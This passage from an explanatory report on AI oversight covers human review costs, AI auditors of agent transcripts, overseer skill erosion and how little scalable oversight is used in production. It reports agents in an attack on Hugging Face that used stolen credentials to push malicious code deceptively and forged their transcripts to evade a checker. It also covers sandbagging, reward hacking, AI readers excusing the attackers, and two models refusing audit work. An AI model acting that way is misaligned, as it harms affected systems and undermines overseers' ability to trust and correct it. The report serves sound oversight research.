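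Human raters who marked down suspicious thoughts would create the same incentive, because the result doesn't depend on who applies the penalty. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it cites this run as one reason. Process supervision of a mathematical solution has less of this problem, since the steps are part of the work being judged. But for reasoning to remain useful as evidence, people have to read it without rewarding or punishing it, which limits human signal at every stage of training. The run was small, so the size of the effect in a full production run is unknown.

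### Who reads the work

Long pieces of work make the coverage limit much more severe. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons between research reports, and a specialist needs two hours to check each report. Every comparison involves two of them, so the total is

50,000 × 2 × 2 hours = 200,000 hours

or about 100 person-years. At $125 an hour it would cost $25 million, and 1,000 specialists could finish in five weeks. A large developer could afford that once, if it could find the specialists. Keeping the feedback up to date would be harder. The efficient online method tested at Google DeepMind needed only about 20,000 comparisons, but in over 300 successive rounds. With four hours of reading in each round, the model would spend 52 days waiting for people, even if they worked around the clock.

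METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved far more material than the investigators had time to read. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which recorded less than a week of agents' actions and reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the average transcript was two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read all the transcripts.

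The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check properly. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

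The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested the first account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the action.

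About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model whose copies had taken part. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied in its readings but was not confident that it would have noticed. The attacking agents also wrongly believed that a model would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious forgeries.

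METR judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes its AI readers made, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. Developers face the same choice between human and AI readers during training, with less time to spare, because an investigation can wait for an answer while a training run keeps producing new transcripts.

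*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well models do this reading, using transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. The strongest AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, while wrongly flagging 5% of benign transcripts. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, produced by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. Two of the newest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts at all.

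A false-alarm rate of 5% is low only until misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 800 of them, along with 4,950 innocent ones, so about one flagged transcript in seven is a real case. At half an hour each, people would need nearly 2,900 hours to sort them, and they would never see the 200 that the auditor missed. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are not yet suitable where nearly every case matters, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate is

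(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which here is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or the correct 1%. It depends on knowing the two rates, and those come from transcripts that people have read and labelled. A few thousand careful human labels can therefore calibrate an auditor that reads everything, as long as new misbehaviour looks enough like the old for the rates to hold.

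### Whether overseers keep their skills

A model can help people judge difficult work only if they stay competent enough to use its help. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI gradually erodes that competence. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when something goes wrong.

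AI agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is right if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, because developers can use people's reactions to train later models. An approval given out of habit would then count as evidence that the action was good.

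Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised study of programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, in which using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code without saving much time on average. That is worrying for people entering a field, but it is weaker evidence about professional raters, who already know their subject and spend the day judging. In Google DeepMind's study of fact-checking, raters' unaided accuracy rose with practice. No study described here has followed the same raters for a year or more to see whether AI help makes them worse at judging without it. A developer could test this quite easily by giving raters some cases without help each month.

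Opportunities for practice are shrinking fast inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code increased. This is only an indirect sign of declining attention, since fewer comments might partly reflect better code. Google gave a more conservative account in its October 2026 report, finding that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

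The proposed remedies would deliberately slow the work down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, along with rotating overseers and giving them work that preserves their skills. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't explain a piece, work on it would stop until they could. By August 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a level of automation, by its own measures, that would trigger a limit.

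### Whether anyone uses scalable oversight in production

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. This is true of most of the methods researchers have tested. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment, and Anthropic's one trial of a weak-to-strong method in its production training system produced no clear improvement.

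OpenAI comes closest to an exception. When it announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to bring similar critics into the work of its human labellers. If it followed through, people have been using AI critiques to produce real training labels, which is a clear case of scalable oversight. However, the announcement described a plan and gave no results from production.

AI feedback is harder to classify. Anthropic presented Constitutional AI as a way to supervise models with less human labour, and has said publicly that it uses the method to train Claude. This is a documented case of scalable oversight in the term's 2016 sense, making the most of scarce human attention, so the statement is wrong if the term is used that way. The method does not meet the later definition, supervising a system that may outperform its supervisor, because it has no way to expose a mistake that the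 judge and the policy share.

The absence of documents is also weak evidence about what companies do. Developers that don't publish how many raters they use or how they weight their reward signals could already be giving those raters AI critics without disclosing it. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that no developer has shown that such a method improved a released model.
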